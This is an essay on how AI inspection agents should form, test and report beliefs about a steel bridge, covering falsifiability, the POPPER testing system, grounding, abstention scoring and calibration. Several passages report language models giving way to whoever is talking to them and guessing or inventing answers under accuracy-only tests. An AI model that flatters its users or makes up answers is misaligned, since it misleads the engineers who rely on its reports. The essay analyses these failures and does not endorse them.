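A belief carries one bit of information if it halves the possibilities. The belief that the deck will sag by 2 to 6 mm allows two of the ten bands, so it carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The belief that it will sag by more than 2 mm allows nine bands and carries 0.15 bits, and a belief that allows all ten carries zero bits.

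The first belief is much riskier, since eight of the ten possible results would refute it and only one would refute the second. But it also gains more if it survives. Suppose the 2 to 6 mm prediction comes from the explanation that the studs tying the deck to the girders are intact. A rival explanation is that an unknown number of studs have failed, in which case the deck could sag by anything from 2 to 20 mm. If each explanation spreads its probability evenly over the bands it allows, the first gives each of its bands a probability of 1/2 and the second gives each of its bands 1/9. The engineer measures 5 mm, which both allow. The odds then shift towards intact studs by a factor of

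(1/2) / (1/9) = 4.5.

An agent that started with equal credences in the two explanations should now have a credence of 0.82 in the first. A reading of 13 mm would have refuted the first explanation but not the second.

These figures depend on the bands being equally likely. If nine out of ten bridges of this type sag by 2 to 6 mm, predicting that this one will do so carries only log₂(1 / 0.9) = 0.15 bits, however narrow the range looks. The measure must also be used with the consistency tests, because a contradiction rules out every observation and would otherwise get the highest score. How narrow an answer the agent should give depends on its confidence as well as this score.

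### Beliefs that face tests together, and beliefs that face none

We can rarely test a belief by itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics tests a whole group of assumptions, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to our beliefs in general. Suppose the agent believes that weld 14 has a crack and predicts that an ultrasonic scan will return an echo from it, but no echo comes back. The prediction also depended on the scanner working, so the agent can deduce only that the weld has no crack, the scanner doesn't work, or both. Quine concluded that we can keep any belief, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others.

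The agent can consistently keep its belief in the crack by blaming the scanner for the silence, but this explanation is usually improbable. Suppose the agent had a credence of 0.7 in the crack and, independently, 0.95 in the scanner. A working scanner always detects a crack, and a broken one never returns an echo. The agent's prior probability of silence should have been 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, of which cases with a crack contribute only 0.035. Conditionalisation therefore lowers its credence in the crack from 0.7 to 0.10, but its credence in the scanner only from 0.95 to 0.85. The credence in the crack falls further because it was lower to begin with.

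Popper allowed an extra assumption to rescue a belief only if it made the whole set of beliefs easier to test. Suppose a scan doesn't find a crack that an agent believes is there. The agent may assume that the scanner is broken, because a broken scanner should also miss the known crack in a calibration block, and an engineer can check that in minutes. It may not assume that some interference hid the crack until it specifies what else the interference would affect.

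Mathematical beliefs seem to rule out no observation. The agent might rely on the formula wL²/8 for the greatest bending moment in a simply supported beam of length L under an even load w. If the gauges show a different moment, the engineer will conclude that the load is uneven or the supports are stiff, and will be right not to blame the mathematics. Moral beliefs, such as the belief that the county ought to put drivers' safety before its budget, don't rule out any observation either. Popper required only empirical beliefs to be falsifiable, so these examples don't count against him. We test mathematics by proof and moral claims by argument. Ruling out no observation is a fault only in a belief that the agent presents as a finding about the bridge.

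Some reports mix a factual claim with a value judgement. "The bridge is unsafe" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. An assessor should ask for the two separately.

Probabilistic beliefs are harder to test because they are about the bridge but rule out no single result. If each weld of one type has a 0.3 chance of being cracked, an inspection of 100 welds could find any number of cracked welds from 0 to 100. Popper proposed that scientists treat extremely improbable results as though the belief ruled them out. If the welds are independent, the probability of finding 60 or more cracked is less than one in a billion, so an engineer who found 60 should reject the belief. Such a rule will sometimes reject a true belief, and whoever adopts it has to choose how often to allow that error. Comparing how probable rival explanations make the result,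 as with the studs, avoids a fixed cut-off but requires at least one rival.

### Asking what would count against a belief

An assessor can apply this in three steps. The assessor first asks the agent what observation would count against its belief, and writes down the answer before anyone looks. The assessor then obtains the observation, and finally measures the agent's credence again to see whether it has changed.

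For example, an agent that believes the studs are intact should be able to say that a deflection above 6 mm would count against this. If it can't name any such observation, either the belief isn't empirical or the agent's report is too vague to test, like "broadly as expected". If the deflection under the lorry is then 13 mm and the agent's credence doesn't change, the agent may be blaming the gauge, and Popper's rule applies to that excuse. Or the belief may not depend on the readings at all, even if the agent said it would.

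A belief can also change too easily. Language models often give way to whoever is talking to them, so the assessor should include an irrelevant observation, such as a report that the parapet is green. An agent that lowers its credence in the studs on hearing this isn't responding to evidence. It also helps to present the observation in a fresh conversation, so that the agent can't see its earlier answer and just follow it.

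The procedure takes time, and an agent may have thousands of beliefs. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to design the tests and collect the results.

### Agents that design their own tests

In POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues, one agent takes a hypothesis such as "gene A regulates trait B" and proposes a measurable consequence to test. It sees the column names in the available datasets but not the data, so it cannot choose a test based on the result. A separate check discards proposed tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. A second agent then writes and runs the code for the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

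The system has to combine the results of several tests without becoming more likely to find an effect just because it keeps looking. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect:

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together after each test and counts the hypothesis as validated when the product reaches 10. If there is no effect, the product also averages at most 1 when the system stops, so it has at most a 10% chance of being 10 or more. This should keep the false validation rate to 10%, even though the system decides after each test whether to run another.

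In one run, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein of the immune system. The first test, for physical interactions between proteins, found nothing and had a p-value of 1, which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second, of correlations across tissues, had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, which seems to have halved the product. The fourth, of rare genetic variants, had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, well over the threshold.

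To measure how often POPPER validated false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the datasets, which destroys any real relationship between them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system wrongly validated 8.2% and 8.5% of the hypotheses in two sets about genes. On a broader set that included sociology and economics, the rate was 10.3%, slightly above the target but within the variation between runs. It validated between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance check, the error rates on the gene sets rose to 34% and 30%. The choice of model mattered as much, since Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly validated 78% of the false hypotheses in one of these sets. All the models date from 2024, so the results are a better guide to the method than to what current agents can do.

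Nine computational biologists who did some of the same work had similar error rates and found a similar share of the true hypotheses, but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

As with the acoustic alarms, false results can outnumber true ones when most of the hypotheses are false. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses about a county's bridges were true, the system would validate about 60 of the true ones and 90 of the 900 false ones.

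Shuffled data may also be too easy a test. On a real bridge, a false hypothesis often comes with a real pattern that has another cause. If a loose bracket keeps setting off the alarm at weld 14, a test will correctly find more alarms there than at other welds, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the weld has a crack. POPPER's guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the effect in each test will be absent too, which isn't true in this case. Huang and colleagues classified 17% of the system's failures as this kind, 36% as misread p-values and 28% as ineffective tests.

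Despite its name, the system also reverses Popper's procedure. Each test tries to refute the claim that there is no effect, and a refutation counts in favour of the hypothesis. If no test refutes that claim, the system labels the hypothesis "unvalidated", so no result can refute the hypothesis. Popper wanted scientists to look for observations that their hypothesis forbids. To test the hypothesis that the studs are intact, they would load the deck and look for a deflection above 6 mm.

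### Requiring agents to state when they would be wrong

Marchal and colleagues make falsifiability one of their conditions for trusting an agent, but they use the term more broadly than Popper did. They want the agent to be able to provide an audit trail, the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, the criteria it used to vet its sources, and the weight it gave to conflicting evidence. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper, which lets readers judge how sound a conclusion is.

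Popper's criterion concerns the logical relation between a statement and possible observations, regardless of how anyone arrived at the statement. An agent that predicts a deflection of 2 to 6 mm but can't explain why has made a falsifiable claim, though it fails the condition that Marchal and colleagues set. Another agent might document every source behind its report that the bridge is performing broadly as expected, and still rule out almost no possible observations.

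The two also differ on what counts as a condition of failure. If the agent dates the bridge to 1958 from the signed drawings, it should say that it would withdraw the date if the drawings turned out to be forged. A forgery would remove the support for the date, as the loose bracket removed the alarm's support for a crack. It wouldn't contradict the date, because someone could forge drawings for a bridge that was built in 1958. But a builder's invoice from 1961 for the foundations would. An engineer needs both kinds of condition. An assessor should ask for them separately, because an agent can list many ways it might lose its evidence without naming anything that would show it to be wrong.

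A stated condition also shows little until someone tests it. Marchal and colleagues say that current agents do not on their own look for evidence against their conclusions, so for now an assessor will usually have to supply it.

### Whether the agent's states are about bridges at all

A sentence about a bridge can rule out observations even if nothing in the system that produced it is about bridges. If a random process printed "the deck will sag by 2 to 6 mm", an engineer could still drive a lorry onto the bridge, measure the sag, and refute the sentence if the result fell outside that range. So whether the sentences of a system trained on text have empirical content is a separate question from whether its states are about anything outside the text.

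In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether the symbols that older AI systems manipulated according to rules could refer to things in the world, or had only the meaning that human readers gave them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where every word leads to more words and never to a thing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about language models, which work with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols.

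A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller makes the second answer attractive. A superintelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and replies to each castaway in the other's place. It may write convincingly about coconuts without knowing that the signals refer to anything.

In reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière first distinguish five things that people call grounding. Four of them connect words to sensory images, to other words, to the shared understanding of two speakers or to the contents of a database. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents. A camera lets the inspection agent connect the word "crack" to images, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the images are also representations and something still has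 to make them images of cracks.

Two conditions for referential grounding come from philosophical theories of representation. The first is that an internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Text meets this condition because the people who wrote it dealt with the world. The second is that evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. This gives the state a function, which makes misrepresentation possible.

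Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition, much as Hofweber and colleagues think it can make truth the standard for a model's states. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that recorded which squares were its own, its opponent's or empty. When researchers changed one of these states, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to be enough only in limited areas, since few subjects constrain text as tightly as the rules of a game do. They don't claim that grounded states are beliefs or that a system with them understands anything.

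Anders Søgaard objects that their emphasis on training history has an odd consequence. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025), he imagines a pre-trained model so good that post-training changes nothing. The models before and after are identical, but if only post-training provides reference, only the second model's words refer to things. Anyone who explains function by history has to accept similar cases, such as an exact copy of a heart that came together by chance and so would not have the function of pumping blood. Some philosophers regard that as a reason to reject the view, and Søgaard prefers one on which both a model's internal picture of the world and its links to human speakers contribute to reference.

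Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects instead that language models have the wrong kind of history. Theories of this type were plausible for animals selected for feeding and fleeing, but training selects language models for producing adequate language, and they borrow their connection to the world from human raters. This objection is strongest for a chatbot that only raters have judged. It is weaker for an inspection agent that developers reward according to what they find when they cut welds open, because the cracks themselves then help determine which of the agent's states survive training.

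The most direct denial comes from Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), who argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's intentions are necessary to fix what words mean on a particular occasion, and that language models lack the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat, so they would naturally hear her sentence as true. Yet most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention seems to determine what she said.

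The inspection agent might write, "Weld 14 joins the brace to the girder. It is cracked." Unless something settles whether "it" refers to the weld, the brace or the girder, nothing settles which observations would refute the second sentence. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to unambiguous words, because any string of sounds or letters could have had a different meaning. They think intentions are needed to determine which conventions a speaker is following.

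Someone who thinks machines' words have meaning could look for the state that produced the word "it". If altering the agent's representation of the weld changes the sentence, and altering its representation of the brace doesn't, that is some reason to think the sentence was about the weld. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that such a state isn't an intention to refer to the weld. The dispute is then about what an intention is, which experiments on the agent won't settle.

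Even on their view, people can use a model's outputs to gain true beliefs and knowledge. An engineer can read "it is cracked" as a claim about the weld, test that claim and repair the weld. But if the weld turned out to be sound, the engineer could not say that the agent was wrong, because the agent would not have made a claim.

If the agent's states have content, it may not be what an engineer would expect. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features of the world that matter for its training without dividing the world up as people do. A state that researchers have labelled "crack" might instead track dark lines on steel. It would respond to most cracks, but also to scratches in the paint, and it would miss any crack that the paint covers. The assessor can test for this by showing the agent a sound weld with scratched paint and a cracked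 weld with fresh paint, and recording which one triggers the state.

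## Choosing how specific and how confident to be

Suppose an engineer asks the inspection agent when another steel bridge in the county was built. The drawings are lost, and the agent has only an undated photograph, a maker's mark and a vague newspaper notice. Based on these, its credence is 0.70 that the bridge dates from 1961, 0.85 that it dates from the 1960s, and 0.99 that it dates from the twentieth century. Each wider claim is true whenever a narrower one is, so a coherent agent can't be less confident in the wider claim than in the narrower one.

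If the agent aimed only to avoid falsehood, it would date the bridge to "the twentieth century" or even "some time after 1800", because the vaguest belief is always the safest. The agent can't use a truth norm to choose among these claims, since all of them are true if the bridge dates from 1961. It needs a further standard for how much risk of error to accept for a more useful answer.

### Gaining truths and avoiding errors

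In 1877 the philosopher William Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in 1896 that inquiry has two conflicting aims, gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. Skipper's *Belief Gambles in Epistemic Decision Theory* explains that believing everything is the best way to gain truths and the worst way to avoid errors, while the opposite holds for believing nothing. James thought that each person's temperament had to settle how to balance the two aims.

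To put this in numbers, we can follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in giving a true belief a positive value, R, and a false one a negative value, −W. If withholding belief is worth 0, an agent with credence p does better to believe when pR is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

p > W / (R + W).

If a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good, the agent should believe only what it thinks is more than two-thirds likely. If a false belief is less bad than a true belief is good, the threshold drops below one half. The agent should then believe, of a fair coin that has been tossed but not yet looked at, both that it landed heads and that it landed tails.

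Nearly everyone thinks such gambles are irrational, but Skipper shows that it is surprisingly hard to derive a rule against them from the value of truth. The rule doesn't follow just from assuming that true belief is better than withholding and that withholding is better than false belief. In the calculation above, W must also be at least as large as R, and larger if the agent is to avoid believing on exactly even odds. Skipper finds the assumptions needed to derive the rule hard to justify. The designer of an inspection agent has an easier task, because engineers can say how bad a wrong date would be for them.

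### Levi's trade between information and error

Isaac Levi's *Gambling with Truth* (1967) treats the choice of what to believe as a decision with two goals, truth and information. In the version that Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out, the agent lists the possibilities that it takes seriously. It may then accept any one of them, or any group of them joined by "or". It should choose the claim A with the highest value of

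Q(A) − q × M(A).

Q(A) is the agent's probability for A. M(A) measures how much A leaves open, from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for a claim that excludes nothing. The number q is the agent's boldness. At q = 0 only probability counts, so the agent never goes beyond what it already believes. Levi doesn't allow q to exceed 1 because a contradiction always has a value of 0 and adding no new belief has a value of 1 − q, so an agent with q above 1 would rather contradict itself than add no new belief.

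Olsson's example is a liquid that will turn red, white or blue, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each colour has an M of 1/3. With q at 0.3, "red" is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and "red or white" is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the agent should predict "red". With q at 0.2, the values are about 0.83 and 0.86, so the agent should predict "red or white".

Q and M both add up across possibilities, so the agent can consider each possibility separately. It should rule out a possibility if its probability is less than q times its M. With three colours and q at 0.3, the threshold is 0.10, which rules out white. With q at 0.2, the threshold is about 0.067, and white stays in.

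Under Levi's formula, the agent should answer "the 1960s" for the bridge however bold it is allowed to be, even if its credence in 1961 is 0.70. Suppose it takes seriously the 200 years from 1801 to 2000, gives each an M of 1/200, and has a credence of about 0.017 in each other year of the 1960s. Even at the greatest permitted boldness, it can rule out a year only if its credence in that year is below 1/200, or 0.005, so it can't rule out the rest of the decade. When every year has the same M, the value of an answer depends on how many years it excludes. "1961" excludes 199 and "the 1960s" excludes 190, so giving the exact year adds little. An engineer who needs the exact year would have to give the other years of the 1960s a larger share of M, so that ruling them out is worth more. Using the formula therefore requires a judgement about what the engineer wants to know.

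### Dating the bridge

We can state that judgement more directly by giving each answer a value. Suppose a correct year is worth 3 points, a correct decade 2 and a correct century 1, and that any wrong answer costs c points. An answer with probability p and value v then has an expected score of

p × v − (1 − p) × c.

| Answer | Credence | Value if right | Expected score, c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
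| 1961 | 0.70 | 3 | **2.10** | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The 1960s | 0.85 | 2 | 1.70 | **1.10** | 0.80 |
| The twentieth century | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | **0.93** |

The agent should give the year when there is no penalty for errors, the decade when the penalty is 4, and the century when it is 6. The best answer changes from year to decade at a penalty of about 2.7 and from decade to century at about 5.1. This scheme rewards information only in correct answers, whereas Levi's formula credits a claim for its information even when the claim is false.

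The agent's credences are the same in all three columns, so it can choose an answer to suit the person asking without changing them. An engineer looking up the steel standard for a particular year may want the agent's best guess, while a lawyer drafting a contract may prefer an answer that gives only the century.

Attitudes to error can also affect the credences themselves. Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* connects the riskiness of a set of credences with how sensitive the agent is to different kinds of error, and so with the choice of scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the least risky credence in a crack is 0.5, because the penalty is then the same whether or not there is a crack. If the score treated missed cracks as worse than false alarms, the least risky credence would be above 0.5. In a safety inspection, such caution belongs in the decision about what to report or repair, just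 as the safety margin for the deck belongs in the recommended load limit and not in the agent's belief about the deck's strength.

Olsson objects to Levi calling "red or white" a potential answer to the question of what colour the liquid will be. Someone who asks that question wants a definite colour and will keep looking until they have one. "Red or white" completely answers the more modest question of what the strongest conclusion is that the evidence now supports. Levi could call it a partial answer to the original question, since it rules out blue, but a claim that rules out nothing isn't even a partial answer.

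Levi's reason for allowing such claims still seems right. He argues that doubt comes in degrees, and that anyone who insists on a definite conclusion must show why a partial one would serve the inquiry less well. Olsson's objection mainly affects how the agent should record its answer. When it reports "the 1960s", it should mark the year as unsettled, so that someone who finds the builder's accounts will know they are still worth reading.

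### When to say nothing

Levi's earlier theory, like one that Carl Hempel developed independently, allowed only a single definite answer or complete suspension of judgement. Many tests of language models offer the same choice. For example, a model asked when something happened must either name the year or say "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and the designer wants the agent to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. The right penalty for an error is t/(1 − t). With that penalty, an agent with confidence p expects

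p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving "I don't know" t points and an error none.

At a threshold of 0.75, our agent should not name 1961, because its expected score would be 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20. If the test also gave a full point for the correct decade, answering "the 1960s" would have an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40.

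Leaving out the coarser answers can also make the agent too specific. In the table above, with a penalty of 6 for errors, "1961" still has an expected score of 0.30, so an agent that could choose only between the year and silence should give the year. It would score much higher by giving the century.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests encourage language models to make things up. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

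The first part explains why a pre-trained model makes errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct statement with the apparently easier task of classifying statements as valid or erroneous. Any language model can perform the second task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least

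2 × (its rate of misclassification) − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ,

where δ measures a form of miscalibration that pre-training tends to make small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so the middle term is small too. If the training text contains no pattern from which to work out a birthday, the model will misclassify many of the candidates and must therefore generate many errors.

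A related result gives a rough estimate of how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same probably applies to the dates of small county bridges, which are seldom written about more than once.

Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that all language models must make such errors. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would make none. They then argue that post-training doesn't bring models closer to behaving this way because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, and developers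 who choose between models by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up facts. Letting a model search documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise its score when the search finds nothing.

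The 2025 paper proposes stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, in the main tests as well as in special tests for made-up answers. The penalty for a threshold of 0.75 is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests the claim about incentives on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers used a simple method to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and says nothing if they don't. With GPT-5, this lowered the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a test that counts only correct answers would penalise the method. But it reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. With a 1-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus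 4.5 showed the same pattern. When the instructions stated how the test would score errors and silence, the method improved the average score of all four models at every penalty.

Ranking models by accuracy can be misleading. Of two smaller models tested on the same questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong 76.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. An engineer would have good reason to prefer GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy.

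### Objections to the argument

The experiment shows which methods a test will favour, but not that such tests caused current models to guess. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that the pressure to guess isn't overwhelming, since its developers released it even though it answered "I don't know" to 63% of the questions. The calculation about incentives holds even if other parts of training contribute more to guessing.

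Users also rarely tell a model how confident it must be to answer. The *Nature* paper concedes that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use in this respect. These tests can also check whether a model recognizes, without being told, that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym. An inspection agent needs this ability because an engineer who asks about a load limit won't specify a penalty for wrong answers.

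A model may also be unable to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier team trained a model with penalties of t/(1 − t) and found that it made up answers at much the same rate whatever the threshold. Other researchers had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. He, He and colleagues attribute the failure to a step in the training method that usually removed the effect of the penalty's size.

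After they corrected this, a model with 4 billion parameters declined more questions as the threshold rose. Between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the share it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge. This is evidence against the claim that one model can't do it, but the control is far from exact. If the model had answered only when it had at least a 90% chance of being right, its accuracy at the 0.9 threshold would have been at least 90%.

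Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A speaker can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. If the right year for the bridge is 1961, dating it to 1931 is a worse mistake than dating it to 1962, but the scoring rule gives both the same score.

### Retreating to a coarser answer

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) describes a way to test models that may answer at different levels of detail. The researchers start with ordinary questions that have one stored answer, and have a language model write increasingly coarse versions of it, stopping before they become trivial. For our bridge, the series might be "1961", "the early 1960s" and "the 1960s", with the stored answer first. "A writer" is a trivial answer to who wrote a certain book, because anyone could give it without having heard of the book.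 The researchers then compare the answer from the model being tested with every version in the series. In one condition, they also tell that model to choose a level of detail that fits its uncertainty, or to say that it doesn't know.

An ordinary test would mark "the 1960s" as wrong, although it is true and an engineer might find it useful. This method can count it as correct. But if every level earned full marks, a model would score best by always giving the coarsest answer, so the scoring must also reward detail, as our 3, 2 and 1 points do.

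Conformal methods decide how much less specific a model's answers should be by testing the model on answers that someone has already checked. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies these methods to long answers containing many claims. A user sets an acceptable error rate, and the method removes the least reliable claims until the answer is expected to meet that rate.

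Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 of the agent's old bridge reports, and the agent has given each claim a confidence score. For each report, we find the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. We sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 90th for new reports, removing every claim that scores below it. If a new report comes from the same mix of bridges and questions as the old ones, the chance that it still contains a false claim is at most 10%.

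The guarantee applies to the average report, so the agent may do much worse on an unusual bridge. It also fails if all the checked reports were about steel bridges and the next one is about a masonry arch. A cautious agent could meet the guarantee by deleting nearly everything, since an empty report contains no false claims.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* reduces the last problem by making doubtful claims vaguer instead of removing them. Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, and found a clear trade-off between how specific a model's claims were and how many of them were true. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) sets the level of detail for each claim separately. It cites a 2026 study by Goren and colleagues, which found that making claims vaguer could work better than deleting them in long answers.

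In a bridge report, for example, the agent can keep "the deck is 12 metres wide", change "1961" to "the 1960s", and delete the builder's name if it has no good evidence for one. An engineer will usually learn more from this report than from one that omits both the date and the builder. There has to be a limit on how vague the agent can make a claim, because saying that the bridge "is not recent" would meet almost any target for accuracy.

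### How well current models judge their own confidence

All these methods need confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. In late 2025, many leading models could not provide them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on difficult mathematics problems. Of the leading models tested, only OpenAI's gave useful confidence scores. The others were about as accurate when they stated low confidence as when they stated high confidence. Further training gave a smaller model this ability, so the problem doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of language models.

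The four models in the *Nature* experiment, run in February 2026, adjusted somewhat, declining more questions when the stated threshold was higher. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores unless they used the consistency check. Each would have scored better by saying "I don't know" to every question, so they were answering many questions they should have declined.

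The most recent figures, from October 2026, don't all concern the strongest models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had several models judge whether other models' answers contained made-up material. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both errors and correct judgements were most common at the highest level of confidence. The paper concludes that high confidence from these two models does not reliably indicate a correct judgement. Another model, clef, made only 10% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

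This pattern doesn't by itself show that those models are badly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent makes 900 judgements with a confidence of 0.95 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. On average, it will make 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Most of its errors are at high confidence because most of its judgements are. An engineer who rechecked only the reports such an agent was doubtful about would still miss more than half of the mistakes.

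*CalibraRL* (2026) tested a language model that, like the inspection agent, answers questions from retrieved documents. The model was overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.318, and many of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Over several responses to each question, the model also sometimes answered "I don't know" to some questions that it usually got right when it did answer. Raising the threshold for such a model would remove correct answers while keeping some of its most confident errors.

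A well-calibrated agent may still answer when it should abstain. The *Nature* paper gives the example of a model that gives only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, which would be perfectly calibrated. An assessor should therefore report calibration and, at several confidence thresholds, how often the agent answers and how often those answers are right.

### The most specific information

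"Specificity" is also the name of the rule that evidence about a narrower class overrides evidence about a wider class that contains it. Most birds fly, but penguins don't, so an agent that learns a bird is a penguin should conclude that it doesn't fly. The proportion of all birds that fly is an average over different kinds of bird, and it no longer matters once the agent knows which kind it has. In Pollock's terms, learning that the animal is a penguin undercuts the inference from "bird" to "flies".

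The rule works well for bridges when there is enough data. Suppose inspectors have found cracks in 40 (1%) of 4,000 welds of the same type as weld 14. Suppose also that 300 of these welds lie under leaking joints, and 18 of those (6%) have cracks. If weld 14 is under a leaking joint, the agent should start from 6%.

A narrower class can contain too few cases to be reliable. Suppose one crew made weld 14 during the winter of 1961, and inspectors have examined only two other welds by that crew under leaking joints, one of which is cracked. Using the narrowest class would give weld 14 a 50% chance of being cracked. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That would take the agent back to 6%, but it would also make the agent ignore the crew entirely until it had enough data, and then suddenly rely on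 the crew's record alone.

A better method combines the two classes. The agent can treat the 6% figure as if it were worth, say, 50 earlier inspections of the crew's welds, three of which found cracks. Adding the two real inspections gives

(3 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 0.077.

The crew's record raises the estimate from 6% to about 8%. If inspectors had examined 200 of the crew's welds and found cracks in 100, the same calculation would give 103/250, or 41%, and the crew's own record would largely determine the estimate. The figure of 50 should depend on how much crews differ. If all crews have similar crack rates, we learn very little from two welds by one crew, and the wider class should count for more.

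The rule also doesn't help when neither class contains the other. For example, welds from one workshop might rarely crack, while welds near a bridge's bearings often do. If weld 14 came from that workshop and is near a bearing, the agent needs the crack rate for welds with both features. If that rate isn't available, the agent can use a model of how the two features combine, or leave the question open and ask for an ultrasonic scan.

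## What turns a machine's true belief into knowledge

Suppose each of the bridge's 400 welds has its own crack sensor, and the one on weld 14 reports a crack. The sensor passed its last check, and sensors of this type are usually right, so the agent believes the report. The weld does have a crack, but water got into the sensor a month ago, and the sensor has reported a crack ever since, whatever the weld's condition. If a crew repairs the weld tomorrow, the agent will still believe the weld is cracked.

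The agent's belief is true, and it is justified because the agent had no sign of the fault. Most philosophers would still deny that the agent knows about the crack. Bertrand Russell described a similar case before Gettier did, in which someone looks at a clock at noon without realising that it stopped at midnight.

One explanation is that the agent relied on the false assumption that the sensor was working. Early repairs to the traditional definition of knowledge therefore ruled out beliefs inferred from false ones. Plantinga (1993), in *Warrant and Proper Function*, points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because a thinker can be right by luck without inferring anything from a false belief. The agent may go straight from the word "crack" on the sensor to a belief about the weld, without forming any belief about the sensor.

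An agent may lack knowledge even when its sensor works. In a case by Carl Ginet, people in a farming district have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn, and a driver who doesn't know this happens to look at a real one. Similarly, water might have left three out of every four sensors on the bridge stuck on "crack", while the one on weld 14 still works and correctly reports a crack. Many people would still say that the agent doesn't know about the crack, because it would have believed any of the stuck sensors just as readily.

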